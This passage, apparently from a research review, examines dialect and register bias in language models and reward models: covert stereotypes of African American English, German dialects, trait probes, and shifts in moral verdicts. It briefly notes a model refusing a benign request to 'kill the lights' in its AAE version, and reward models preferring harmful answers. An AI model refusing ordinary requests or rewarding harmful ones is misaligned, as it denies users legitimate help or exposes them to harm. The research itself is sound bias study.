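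The fourth explanation is that reward models have learned how an assistant is supposed to sound. The answers they train on come mostly from chatbots, which write fairly formal SAE. An answer in AAE would then score lower because it doesn't sound like an assistant, whatever the user's dialect. This fits the mirroring result well. It also fits the mixed result for tweets, because a tweet with no prompt doesn't look like an assistant's answer in either dialect.

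Unnatural text and an unexpected voice seem to explain the evidence best, and both could easily contribute. This judgment is tentative because neither study included natural AAE answers to ordinary prompts. An expectation about voice would still disadvantage the dialect, since a reward model that penalizes AAE as unsuitable for an assistant has learned a social convention about who gets to sound helpful and competent.

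### Controls that would separate them

A better test would use ordinary prompts and answers written by AAE speakers. The researchers could give all the writers the same list of facts and ask for an answer in each dialect, so that neither version is a rewrite of the other. They would also need SAE answers damaged as much as the rule-generated AAE answers, matched for the number of changes and for how improbable those changes made the text.

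The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Damaged SAE answer | Natural AAE answer | Natural AAE answer that the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of AAE | Smaller penalty than rule-made AAE | Penalty | Penalty |
| Unnatural text | Same penalty as rule-made AAE | No penalty | No penalty |
| Unfamiliarity | Same penalty as rule-made AAE | Penalty | Somewhat smaller penalty |
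| Unexpected voice | Penalty | Penalty | Little or no penalty |

Testing whether the models are biased against AAE or just unfamiliar with it would require comparing it with a dialect that is equally hard to predict but doesn't carry the same stereotypes. Adding formal AAE and casual SAE, so that the two dialects could be compared in the same register, would show whether the models penalise the dialect or just a relaxed tone, which the spelling rules suggest to most readers. Scoring text with only the grammar rules applied would be an easy first step, since the tools already apply the grammar and spelling rules separately.

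### A quality score or a moral judgment

Both studies measure a single score that combines correctness, helpfulness, safety and tone, and neither measures whether the writer is honest or kind. In the benchmark, the writer is supposed to be an assistant, so there is hardly a person to judge. The penalty disappears on the tweets, which were written by people.

Some of the benchmark's items have moral content, because the better answer refuses a harmful request. A reward model that gets these wrong in AAE has failed to detect harm. That could be dangerous for users, but it is different from a negative judgement of people who speak AAE, and it can even be the opposite error. The models that preferred "1234" or instructions for murder had become too lenient.

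One of Mire and colleagues' examples goes the other way. A user asks how to "kill the lights" in a room, and in the AAE version a model prefers a refusal that treats the request as dangerous. Only the answers were in AAE, because the rules left the user's question unchanged. The question therefore contained no dialect from which the model could infer anything about the user, even though the preference looks like suspicion of an AAE speaker.

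Comparing the drop in accuracy on safety items with the drop on arithmetic would show whether models become worse at judging harm in particular or quality in general. The published examples include both kinds of item. Elle's problems cover algorithms, mathematics, logic and planning, so a lower reward for a correct answer to one of them has no moral meaning.

These tests could still miss moral judgments reflected in a reward model's scores. A researcher could prompt the model with a short text in SAE or AAE and a request for one word that describes the writer, then compare its scores for "honest" and "dishonest", and separately for "clever" and "stupid". This would extend Elle's one-word method from isolated tokens to people, and the separate comparisons would distinguish competence from character.

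## What language models infer about a writer's character

A reward model scores a text, but the score doesn't show what the model associates with the writer. To study those associations, researchers have asked language models to describe a writer, choose a job for them or sentence them for a crime. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to do this for African American English (AAE), and most later work builds on its method.

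### Matched-guise probing

Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise experiment, in which listeners rate the same speaker in two dialects. They started from the 2,019 AAE tweets and SAE rewrites that Mire and colleagues later gave to reward models. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE rewrite begins "I am so happy".

The researchers put each tweet into a frame such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be". A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, so they could look up the probability of "lazy" after the AAE tweet and after the SAE tweet. They took the logarithm of the ratio and averaged it over all the pairs:

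q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(x after AAE tweet i) / p(x after SAE tweet i) ]

Here x is the adjective and n is the number of pairs. A positive q means the adjective is more probable after AAE. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after one AAE tweet and 0.2% after its SAE version, the pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. Some adjectives are common after any text, but this raises both probabilities, so the effect cancels out. However, q measures only relative changes, so an adjective that goes from one in a million to two in a million scores as high as one that goes from 10% to 20%.

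Small changes to a frame can shift a model's predictions, so the researchers used nine frames. They also ran a version with unrelated tweets in each dialect. This version is closer to real use, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things, but any gap between the dialects could come from the topics instead. The two versions gave mostly similar findings, and the main results combine them.

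The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, in which students chose the traits they considered typical of various ethnic groups. The original list had 84 adjectives, but only 37, including "intelligent", "lazy", "honest", "kind" and "cruel", were single tokens for every model.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which date from 2022 and 2023 and are now old too, had been tuned on human preferences. The other ten date from around 2019.

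### Covert and overt stereotypes

For comparison, the researchers used prompts that named race instead of showing a tweet, such as "A person who is black tends to be". The table gives Hofmann and colleagues' lists of the five adjectives that each family of models associated most strongly with AAE and with Black people.

| Model | After AAE tweets (covert) | After naming race (overt) |
|---|---|---|
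| GPT-2 | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| RoBERTa | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy | passionate, musical, radical, loud, artistic |
| T5 | dirty, ignorant, rude, stupid, lazy | radical, passionate, musical, artistic, ambitious |
| GPT-3.5 | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
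| GPT-4 | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |

The gap is widest in the two models trained on human feedback. An audit limited to asking GPT-4 about Black people would have found only positive descriptions.

The covert adjectives are closer to what Princeton students said about Black Americans in 1933 than to what students said later. GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 for agreement with the 1933 answers and 0.23 for agreement with those from 2012, where chance would give 0.16. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments.

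That comparison is uneven because, as Nguyen and Rosseel point out, the students answered questions about a named group while the models responded to tweets. People also soften what they say about a named group. It is fairer to compare the students' adjectives with the models' overt ones, which were more favourable in every family except GPT-2. We don't know which adjectives people would choose after reading the tweets.

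The flaws in the SAE rewrites matter here too. In one, "finna", which means "about to", became "finally". In another, a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed became "a guy". A model could associate "rude" with the slur and not with the grammar.

### Grammar, other dialects and plain errors

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether grammar alone was enough to evoke the stereotype by presenting eight features of AAE one at a time, in short phrases without slurs or topics. They measured stereotype strength as the average q of the adjectives from the 1933 stereotype minus the average q of the other adjectives. "She be drinking", compared with "she's usually drinking", had a strength of 0.111, which means the stereotypical adjectives became about 12% more probable relative to the rest. The dropped copula scored 0.058 and the missing -s in "she sing" only 0.013, but all eight features scored above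 zero.

The spelling "-in" for "-ing", which isn't specific to African American English (AAE), scored 0.049, so part of the association with AAE is probably an association with casual register.

The models might respond the same way to any dialect, or to any mistake. To check these alternative explanations, the researchers tested the models on stories in three dialects and on SAE tweets in which each word had a 25% chance of a random change.

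| Text compared with SAE | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 0.097 |
| SAE tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
| Stories in AAE | 0.029 |
| Stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| "He am going" for "he is going" | −0.005 |

Random errors had a large effect, half that of AAE. Hofmann and colleagues reply that random changes sometimes create AAE features by accident, for example by deleting "is". They also found the garbled tweets much harder for the models to predict than the AAE tweets, so if the models were simply penalizing unfamiliar text, the garbled tweets should have had the larger effect. The last row gives the best evidence. "He am going" is plainly wrong but isn't associated with any group that people stereotype, and it had no effect.

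The comparison of dialects is less convincing. In RoBERTa, Indian English scored 0.046, nearly as high as AAE at 0.053, and in T5 the AAE stories had no significant effect. The measure also counts only stereotypes about Black Americans, so a low score for Indian English doesn't rule out other stereotypes about its speakers.

All these controls used GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. In a smaller check on GPT-3.5, sentences with at least three AAE features had a strength of 0.174, compared with 0.072 for sentences with one. There is no equivalent check for GPT-4 because OpenAI revealed only the five most probable words after each prompt.

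### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues then turned from adjectives to decisions, measuring how strongly the models associated 84 occupations with each dialect. "Psychologist", "professor" and "economist" were among those least associated with AAE, and "cook", "soldier" and "guard" were among the most. Singers, musicians and comedians also ranked high, which fits an old stereotype about Black Americans and entertainment.

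Across the models, occupations the models associated more strongly with AAE had lower prestige in a US survey, and the association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. According to the article's main text, this trend held in every model, but the supplementary results show no significant relationship for GPT-3.5, and the analysis could not be run for GPT-4. The prestige finding therefore depends on models from around 2019.

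In another test, the models completed a sentence about the writer's IQ with "high" or "low". They answered "low" for 67.0% of the AAE tweets and 60.3% of the SAE tweets. GPT-3.5 had the widest gap, answering "low" for 36.7% of the AAE tweets and 16.1% of the SAE tweets.

For the criminal trials, the researchers gave the model a prompt that described someone as accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as the defendant's words and ended with "He should be". They compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", after correcting for each word's probability without a tweet. In a second test, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the options were a life sentence and a death sentence.

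| Model | Convicted, AAE (%) | Convicted, SAE (%) | Death, AAE (%) | Death, SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3 | 63.6 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | 72.7 | 60.9 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| T5 | n/a | n/a | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| All | 68.7 | 62.1 | 27.7 | 22.8 |

Contrary to the overall pattern, two small models chose the death penalty less often for AAE tweets than for SAE tweets. The rates were 24.6% and 28.8% for the base version of RoBERTa, and 11.1% and 16.5% for the base version of T5. On convictions, the newer models had the larger gaps between AAE and SAE. GPT-4's gap was 14.5 percentage points, more than twice the overall figure. (T5's vocabulary contains neither "convicted" nor "acquitted".)

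The tweets were about dreams, exams and bedtimes. Neither version described the crime or contained evidence for or against the defendant, so something about the writer must have mattered. The test doesn't show what it was. A model might associate AAE with dishonesty, with poverty, or with news reports about Black defendants. Paver's British listeners based their expectations of crime more on a speaker's apparent status than on trustworthiness, and a language model trained on human writing could easily have picked up the same pattern.

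Experiments by Hofmann and colleagues show that dialect can change a model's decision when the model has no other information. They don't show how much dialect matters when there is real evidence. No court would determine punishment by having a model complete a statement about a defendant's tweets, and Hofmann and colleagues oppose using models for such decisions at all.

### Size and human feedback

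Larger models predicted African American English better and, on average, had stronger covert stereotypes, but the trend was uneven. In T5, stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest version to 0.113 in the largest. In GPT-2, it stayed at about 0.09, although the largest version has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest.

To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The overt adjectives changed from "aggressive", "loud", "radical", "musical" and "lazy" to the flattering list in the table above. Their average favourability, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from about −0.2 to 1.0. Three of the five covert adjectives also changed, but the new list was about as unfavourable as the old one, averaging −1.03 compared with −1.15. Covert stereotype strength rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that could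 easily be due to chance.

The article accurately describes human feedback as widening the gap between covert and overt stereotypes, but the gap grew because the overt stereotypes improved. The results show that preference training failed to remove the covert stereotypes, but they are not good evidence that it made them worse. Christian and colleagues similarly found that leanings from pretraining survived a large amount of preference data in reward models. The article's comparison also covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI changed more than the feedback between them, including the base model.

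Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Developers know about overt racism, so they filter it out and train against it. But common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE writers alike. Mire and colleagues' estimates suggest that those datasets contain hardly any AAE.

### Rating two tweets side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed their models one tweet at a time, but people often use models to compare texts, for instance to rank applicants. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues used the same 2,019 pairs to test both situations in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), then tried to reduce the gaps by fine-tuning.

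The researchers asked three models to score each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits in six opposed pairs, such as intelligence and stupidity or politeness and rudeness. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one that the article calls GPT-4.0-mini, apparently GPT-4o mini. All three came out in 2024 and had gone through training intended to discourage racist output.

When the models scored the tweets separately, they rated Standard American English more favorably on nearly every trait. Most effects were small or medium. Cohen's d was 0.59 to 0.69 for articulation but below 0.2 for determination. Most gaps grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. In DeepSeek-V3, d rose by an average of 52%, and 11 of the 12 traits showed at least a medium effect.

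Part of this increase could come from how Kondapally and colleagues calculate d, which is the average difference within pairs divided by the spread of those differences. A model that scores two tweets in one response may score them more consistently with each other, which would reduce the spread and raise d even if the average gap stayed the same. But the average absolute differences grew as well, so the effect is probably real.

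The two tweets have the same meaning and the prompt requires a score for each, so there is little except the wording that would lead a model to score them differently. Side-by-side comparison of matched pairs is therefore an extreme case. Two job applicants differ in what they say as well as how they say it, and the content might reduce the influence of dialect.

The effect sizes below compare traits using the published average scores from the side-by-side test. Each is the difference in average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and a positive number means that SAE scored higher.

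| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.94 |
| Sophistication | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| Intelligence | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Politeness | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Calmness | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Determination | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The largest effects are on ratings of how well someone expresses themselves. For example, in one pair of tweets, the AAE version omits the verb in describing a man "up stairs right now" and ends with "nite nite". It scored 5 for incoherence and the SAE version scored 2, although both are easy to understand. Both scored 3 for intelligence, 5 for politeness and 1 for rudeness. The SAE version also corrected the spelling and punctuation, so register may account for some of the difference in coherence.

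These scores call for caution. For GPT-4.0-mini, the article reports that the SAE tweets had an average aggression of 1.20 with a standard deviation of 1.08. This is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5, where an average of 1.20 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.87. Llama 3.1 8B refused to score about 40% of the tweets presented separately but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of results cover different tweets. Two other Llama models had smaller covert gaps than Llama 3.1 8B in the side-by-side test.

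Kondapally and colleagues worded their prompts to ask about the "content" of each tweet, not about the writer, to avoid stereotyping people. But the side-by-side prompt has the model list its scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2", which blurs the distinction between judging a text and judging its writer.

### Naming a race and naming a dialect

Kondapally and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt named each tweet's dialect. In the side-by-side test, this widened the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini. They present the result as contrary to that of Hofmann and colleagues, who found overt stereotypes milder than covert ones.

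The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no text, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and also showed the tweet. The overt condition in the Kondapally study is therefore its covert condition plus a label. The label's effect also depends on how the tweets are compared. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama scored tweets separately, naming the dialect made the gaps smaller, which contradicts the study's statement that labels intensify bias "across all models and traits".

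*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested how ten models respond to the name of a language variety and, separately, to text written in it. Each prompt presented two writers. In one condition, the prompt only named what each wrote in, such as standard German and "Alemannic German dialect". In the other, it showed a passage by each writer without naming the variety. The study covered seven varieties, including Bavarian, Low German and North Frisian.

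The models first assigned adjectives to the two writers. The bias score is the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype of standard speakers, plus the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype of dialect speakers, minus 1. If four of the standard writer's five adjectives mean "educated" and four of the dialect writer's five mean "uneducated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Complete agreement with the stereotypes gives 1, and no association gives 0.

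The models then made decisions, such as which writer should visit a career fair's stall for psychiatrists and which should visit the stall for farmworkers. All ten models showed bias in both tasks, and they showed more when the dialect was named than when it was shown in a text. The models saw no text when the dialect was named, so the label can't have been adding to a text's effect.

The most likely explanation is that developers train models not to disparage racial groups and have given much less thought to dialects. The word "Black" would then trigger caution where "Alemannic" or "AAVE" does not. This would reconcile the three studies' findings, but none of the studies tested it. A direct test would give the same models the same frames, naming the race in one condition, naming the dialect in another, and showing only the text in a third.

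Some of the German result may also come from using Wikipedia articles written in dialect as the passages. An encyclopedia article suggests an educated writer in any variety, so these passages may have weakened the stereotype that the label alone evoked. GPT-4o translated them into standard German and a native speaker corrected the translations, so both versions are fairly formal. This makes bias against the dialect passages hard to attribute to slang or careless typing, which is an advantage over using tweets.

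One of the ten models, GPT-5 Mini, was released in 2025 and is the newest in any of these studies of trait judgments. So the bias had not disappeared by then, at least for German, but we can't tell from these studies whether it persists in models released in 2026.

### Warmth and competence inside the model

A model trained to be agreeable may not report an unflattering association, so researchers have also looked for such associations in its internal states. Deas and McKeown first asked three small models directly, having them write messages as users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and then judge whether the user seemed warm or cold, competent or incompetent. When the prompt presented the message as the questioner's own, the models tended to call the user warm and competent, which reduced their accuracy to about chance.

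The researchers trained linear probes. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to predict a label. One set of probes predicted "warm" or "cold", and another predicted "competent" or "incompetent". The training data were about 275,000 messages that each model had written on request. On messages it had not seen, a good probe was right about 80 to 90% of the time for warmth and 75 to 85% for competence.

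Deas and McKeown then applied the probes for Llama 3.1 8B to 400 tweets. The more a tweet resembled AAE, according to a classifier, the less competent (r = −0.52) and less warm (r = −0.32) its writer appeared. Dialect was associated with about 27% of the variation in competence and 10% of the variation in warmth (r²). The tweets also differed in topic and tone.

On matched pairs, the t-statistic was −24.78 for the difference in competence and −3.89 for the difference in warmth. (A t-statistic is an average difference divided by its margin of uncertainty.) Both differences are significant, but t grows with the number of comparisons, and Deas and McKeown pooled the results of five versions of each probe on the same pairs, which inflates both values. The ratio of the two t-statistics is more informative. If both tests used the same number of comparisons, the standardised effect on competence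 was about six times the effect on warmth.

When asked for a message from someone caring but unintelligent, Llama wrote one full of misspellings such as "computors". Its low-competence messages in general contained more informal words and internet slang, including "gonna" and "aight". A probe trained on these messages learns to associate such spellings with incompetence. This is a weakness when the probe is applied to AAE tweets, many of which contain similar spellings. The result shows that Llama's portrayal of an incompetent user overlaps with AAE in style. It is less clear whether the model draws any conclusion about an AAE writer.

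The same weakness may make the warmth effect look too small. Warm and cold messages differed mostly in word choice, while competent and incompetent ones differed more in style. Because matched pairs keep the content the same, they leave a warmth probe little to detect.

Deas and McKeown also found that the probes' readings predict how models answer. They had a much larger model rate the answers to the first messages of 2,000 real conversations. Higher warmth and higher competence readings were each associated with better-rated answers in all three models. Other things being equal, replies to messages at the bottom of the competence scale contained two to three times as many hedging terms as replies to those at the top. Warmth had no consistent relationship with hedging.

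This could mean that models give worse answers to people who write in ways associated with incompetence. But a vague question also sounds less competent, and it is harder to answer well and may deserve a hedged reply. The analysis controlled for length but not for clarity, and it didn't compare dialects. A better test would give a model the same question in AAE and SAE and check whether the probe's reading explains any difference in the answers.

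### Spelling and social class

Dialect combines many cues, but Nguyen and Rosseel isolated one by giving models and people their pairs of tweets that differ in a single spelling, with nearly the same instructions. Across seven types of spelling variation, the models' ratings of formality, carefulness and age generally correlated strongly with people's. Models and people differed more in how they spread their ratings over the scale and in how they treated particular types of spelling. This is the closest match between people and models in this literature, and it suggests that models have learned the social meaning of casual spelling largely as readers understand it. However, carefulness is closer to competence than to character, since a careless writer who types "nvr" can still be honest.

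There is evidence that language models connect social class with writing style. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities concerned with poverty and frugality, and from others devoted to pursuits such as golf and sailing. They had four models, including GPT-5, complete each text from its first 25 words.

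The models adapted only slightly to the writer's style when the prompt didn't name the writer's status. When it did, all four exaggerated the differences between classes, using shorter words than real lower-status writers on Reddit and longer words than real upper-status ones. So the models have stereotypes of how people of each class write. The experiment doesn't show whether they would also rate lower-status writers less favorably, because it didn't have them rate anyone.

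### Competence, warmth and morality

The evidence is strongest for judgments of competence. Every study that compared dialects found that models associate the nonstandard dialect with less intelligence, education or sophistication, whether researchers measured word probabilities, scores, decisions or internal states.

Whether models judge dialect writers to be warm depends on how they are tested. In surveys, Germans rate speakers of Bavarian and Saxon as friendlier than speakers of standard German. Bui and colleagues found the opposite in models when they used an adjective task, where the models associated dialect writers with words such as "unfriendly" and "hostile". In a decision task, the same models followed the human stereotype and tended to match the dialect writer with a chatty new colleague instead of a distant one. The adjective result could arise if a model simply gives the nicer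 words to the standard writer. The decision result may reflect talkativeness more than kindness.

Very little of this evidence concerns morality. Kondapally and colleagues' 12 traits include no measure of honesty, and the closest are politeness and aggression. The warmth probes combine morality with sociability. Deas and McKeown mention this distinction but did not test it. In the lists that Hofmann and colleagues published, "rude" and "aggressive" describe conduct, but a rude person can still be honest. "Suspicious" could mean either distrustful or untrustworthy.

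Their data contain indirect evidence. Across all 37 adjectives, the models tended to associate less favourable ones more strongly with AAE, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The equivalent correlation in people's 2012 answers about African Americans was close to zero. Since "honest" and "kind" are favourable words, they probably tended to rank low for AAE. But a correlation of −0.64 allows many exceptions. In the smallest T5 model, for example, "faithful" and "loyal" were among the five adjectives most associated with AAE. A general preference for pleasant words after SAE would also produce the correlation without any specific link between AAE and dishonesty.

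Hofmann and colleagues have released their data and code, so this gap could be filled without a new experiment. Their word list already includes "honest", "faithful", "generous", "kind" and "cruel". Anyone could compute the scores of these five words for the open models and compare them with the scores for "intelligent", "ignorant" and "stupid".

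## Whether verdicts and decisions change when only the wording does

A model that associates a dialect with laziness might still judge a theft the same way whichever dialect it is described in. No published study seems to have tested whether language models judge the same act more harshly when someone recounts it in African American English (AAE), or in casual instead of formal English. The closest experiments on moral judgment change other features of a story, such as its pronouns or the narrator's mood. Other studies change the writing style but examine practical decisions about complaints and medical symptoms.

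### Rewording a moral dilemma

In the closest of the moral experiments, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. One language model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault.

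Trivial edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. The researchers also ran the original posts three times to see how often verdicts change by chance, and 8.3% of the posts got mixed verdicts. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a post counts towards the 8.3% if any of its three verdicts differs, while an edited post gets only one new verdict, which the researchers compared with the majority of the original three. Chance alone should change roughly 3 to 6% of verdicts when measured the second way, so the edits probably had a small effect.

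Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. One of these rewrites, which came close to a change of register, kept the first person but replaced the forum's language with a neutral account ending "Am I at fault?" It altered 21.3% of verdicts. But the researchers also adapted their instructions to each format, and instructions can affect verdicts just as much. With unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, altered 22.5% of verdicts.

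The point-of-view rewrites tended to move blame from one party to both or neither, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a harsher one. The study suggests that an effect of dialect might appear in cases where a model originally found nobody at fault, because those verdicts were the least stable. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports a similar pattern across nine prompt languages. Models' moral ratings differed more between languages when a story left it unclear whether an institution had failed than when the failure was explicit.

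### Pronouns, feelings and circumstances

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 claims such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", made 27 versions of each that differed only in whom the claim was about, and had nine models call them fair or unfair. Grok 4, the most accurate of the nine, was 19.6% more likely to call a claim fair when it referred to one non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9% more likely to call a claim unfair when it addressed a group of men.

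Those are the two most extreme of the 27 versions. Grok 4's accuracy varied much less between first-person versions (77.1%) and second-person ones (73.9%). The strongest effects also came from naming a gender, sometimes in odd sentences such as "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise". These effects are overt bias, so they are weak evidence of what happens when only the style changes.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to the narrator's account, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7. In most models, positive feelings raised the average rating and negative ones lowered it. The shifts were largest in the small model Qwen-3-8B, at about 1.2 points in each direction.

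Saim and Jiang had models rate groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. They added the same feeling to all four and counted how often the unreasonable claims got the higher average rating. This happened in 20% of the groups for Llama 3.1 8B when the feeling was negative, and in 3 or 4% for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, regardless of the kind of feeling. According to the article's abstract, emotions reversed up to 20% of binary moral judgments, but the models gave ratings, and the 20% is a share of groups.

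Four people also rated 100 of the situations. Their average rating was 3.82 without a feeling, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Saim and Jiang see an alignment gap between people and models, but four raters are too few to support much of a conclusion about people, especially as one of them rated situations 0.85 points higher when a negative feeling was added. A feeling is also arguably evidence, since someone who does a questionable thing with remorse may deserve a different judgment from someone who does it with joy, whereas "he don't" and "he doesn't" describe the same conduct.

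The size of these effects can be compared with the effect of changing a dilemma's relevant circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would help someone. They spelled out the benefits, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the narrator's family. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and people in a small survey shifted by 8 to 12 points. If dialect had an effect that large, a speaker's grammar would influence a model's decision about as much as whether the victims were relatives.

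### People answering in Venetian

The language of a moral question can affect people's answers even when nobody looks down on that language. Peressotti, Lorenzoni and Miozzo (2023), in *Moral judgments in native, regional, and foreign languages*, tested 262 speakers of both Italian and Venetian, a regional language that people in north-eastern Italy use mainly with family and friends. Participants heard moral statements in one of the two languages, chosen at random, and rated their agreement from 0 to 5.

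Participants agreed more strongly in Venetian than in Italian with statements about harm, such as that it can never be right to kill a human being (an average of 3.56 versus 3.26). Their averages were also higher in Venetian for fairness (3.96 versus 3.81) and purity (3.12 versus 3.09). The article reports an effect on all three, but its analysis pooled these participants with a second group, who answered in Italian or English. The fairness effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the purity effect came almost entirely from the English speakers, so only the result for harm is convincing.

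Peressotti and colleagues point out that schools, churches and the media use Italian. They suggest that people hearing a question in Italian recall a wider range of moral views, which tempers their answers. They did not test this explanation. A language model might likewise judge an act differently when it is described in AAE, without any prejudice against AAE speakers, because of the moral talk that accompanied the dialect in its training text.

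The participants in this experiment, though, stated their own principles in a language they had grown up with, whereas the missing experiment would have people judge a stranger's conduct from the stranger's account of it.

### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would need accounts of many acts, ranging from plainly wrong to contested. Writers fluent in both dialects would work from the same list of facts and produce formal and casual versions in each. In separate sessions, the model would rate how wrong the act was, how much blame the person deserved, and how honest and how competent the writer seemed. The design needs several controls:

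| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Formal and casual versions in both dialects | Whether register or dialect changes the verdict |
| The same facts from the person who did the act and from a bystander | Whether the model is judging the act or the speaker |
| Two independent versions in the same dialect and register | How much any change of wording matters |
| Repeated runs, with the possible verdicts in different orders | How much verdicts vary by chance |
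| A changed moral fact, such as returning stolen money | Whether the model responds to what should matter |
| Factual questions about the account | Whether the model understood it |

The bystander control is imperfect because a model may assume that the bystander and the person described come from the same community. Adding a version in which they are strangers from different cities would help.

Matching the meaning would be the hardest part. "Be" marks habitual action in AAE, so "He be taking money from the till" means "He often takes money from the till". If a researcher paired it with "He is taking money from the till" instead, a harsher verdict on the AAE version would be justified, because only that version describes repeated theft. Speakers of AAE would have to check every pair. They and other people should also judge the sentences themselves, so that the researchers could tell whether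 a model had added a bias or reproduced one.

The test would also have to be large. Suppose rewording changes 8% of verdicts for reasons unrelated to dialect, equally often in each direction. With one pair of versions per story, a study would need about 1,600 stories for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in how often the model condemns the act. Detecting a difference of half a percentage point would take about 25,000. Writing several versions of each story would reduce the number of stories needed.

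### Thirty-six versions of one complaint

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), an October 2026 audit, used many of these controls, though it concerned remedies for bank customers, not moral verdicts. It started from complaints that US consumers had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles, one for every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three socioeconomic levels.

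Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy such as correcting a record, and money. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each name one option, while a model called Jev gives each option a probability. Priest first explored 2,000 complaints, then ran the main tests on 1,000 new ones. Priest had registered the hypotheses in advance and tested them only once, which prevents a researcher from searching the data until a pattern turns up.

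Complaints written in styles typical of older, better-educated and richer people received slightly more generous remedies, while the kind of place a style was typical of made no detectable difference. On the held-out complaints, the largest gap between groups in how often a system awarded money was 0.47 percentage points, in favour of college-educated styles in GPT-4o-mini. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high and low socioeconomic status in the same model. Low-status versions received money 8.3% less often than high-status ones.

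GPT-4o-mini's education gap is larger for getting any remedy than for getting money. Priest scored the three outcomes 0, 1 and 2, and the gap on that scale was 0.032. The average score equals the share of complaints that get any remedy plus the share that get money, so subtracting the 0.47-point gap in money from 3.2 points leaves a gap of about 2.7 points in getting any remedy. So about 27 more of every 1,000 complaints would get a remedy if written in a college-educated style rather than a high-school one.

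Individual decisions varied more than the group averages.

| System | Complaints awarded money (%) | Two styles of one complaint get different decisions on money (%) | Complaints with mixed decisions on money across the 36 styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 6.3 | 22.9 |
| Jev, set to award money as often as GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| Jev, set to award money as often as GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 2.6 | 10.0 |

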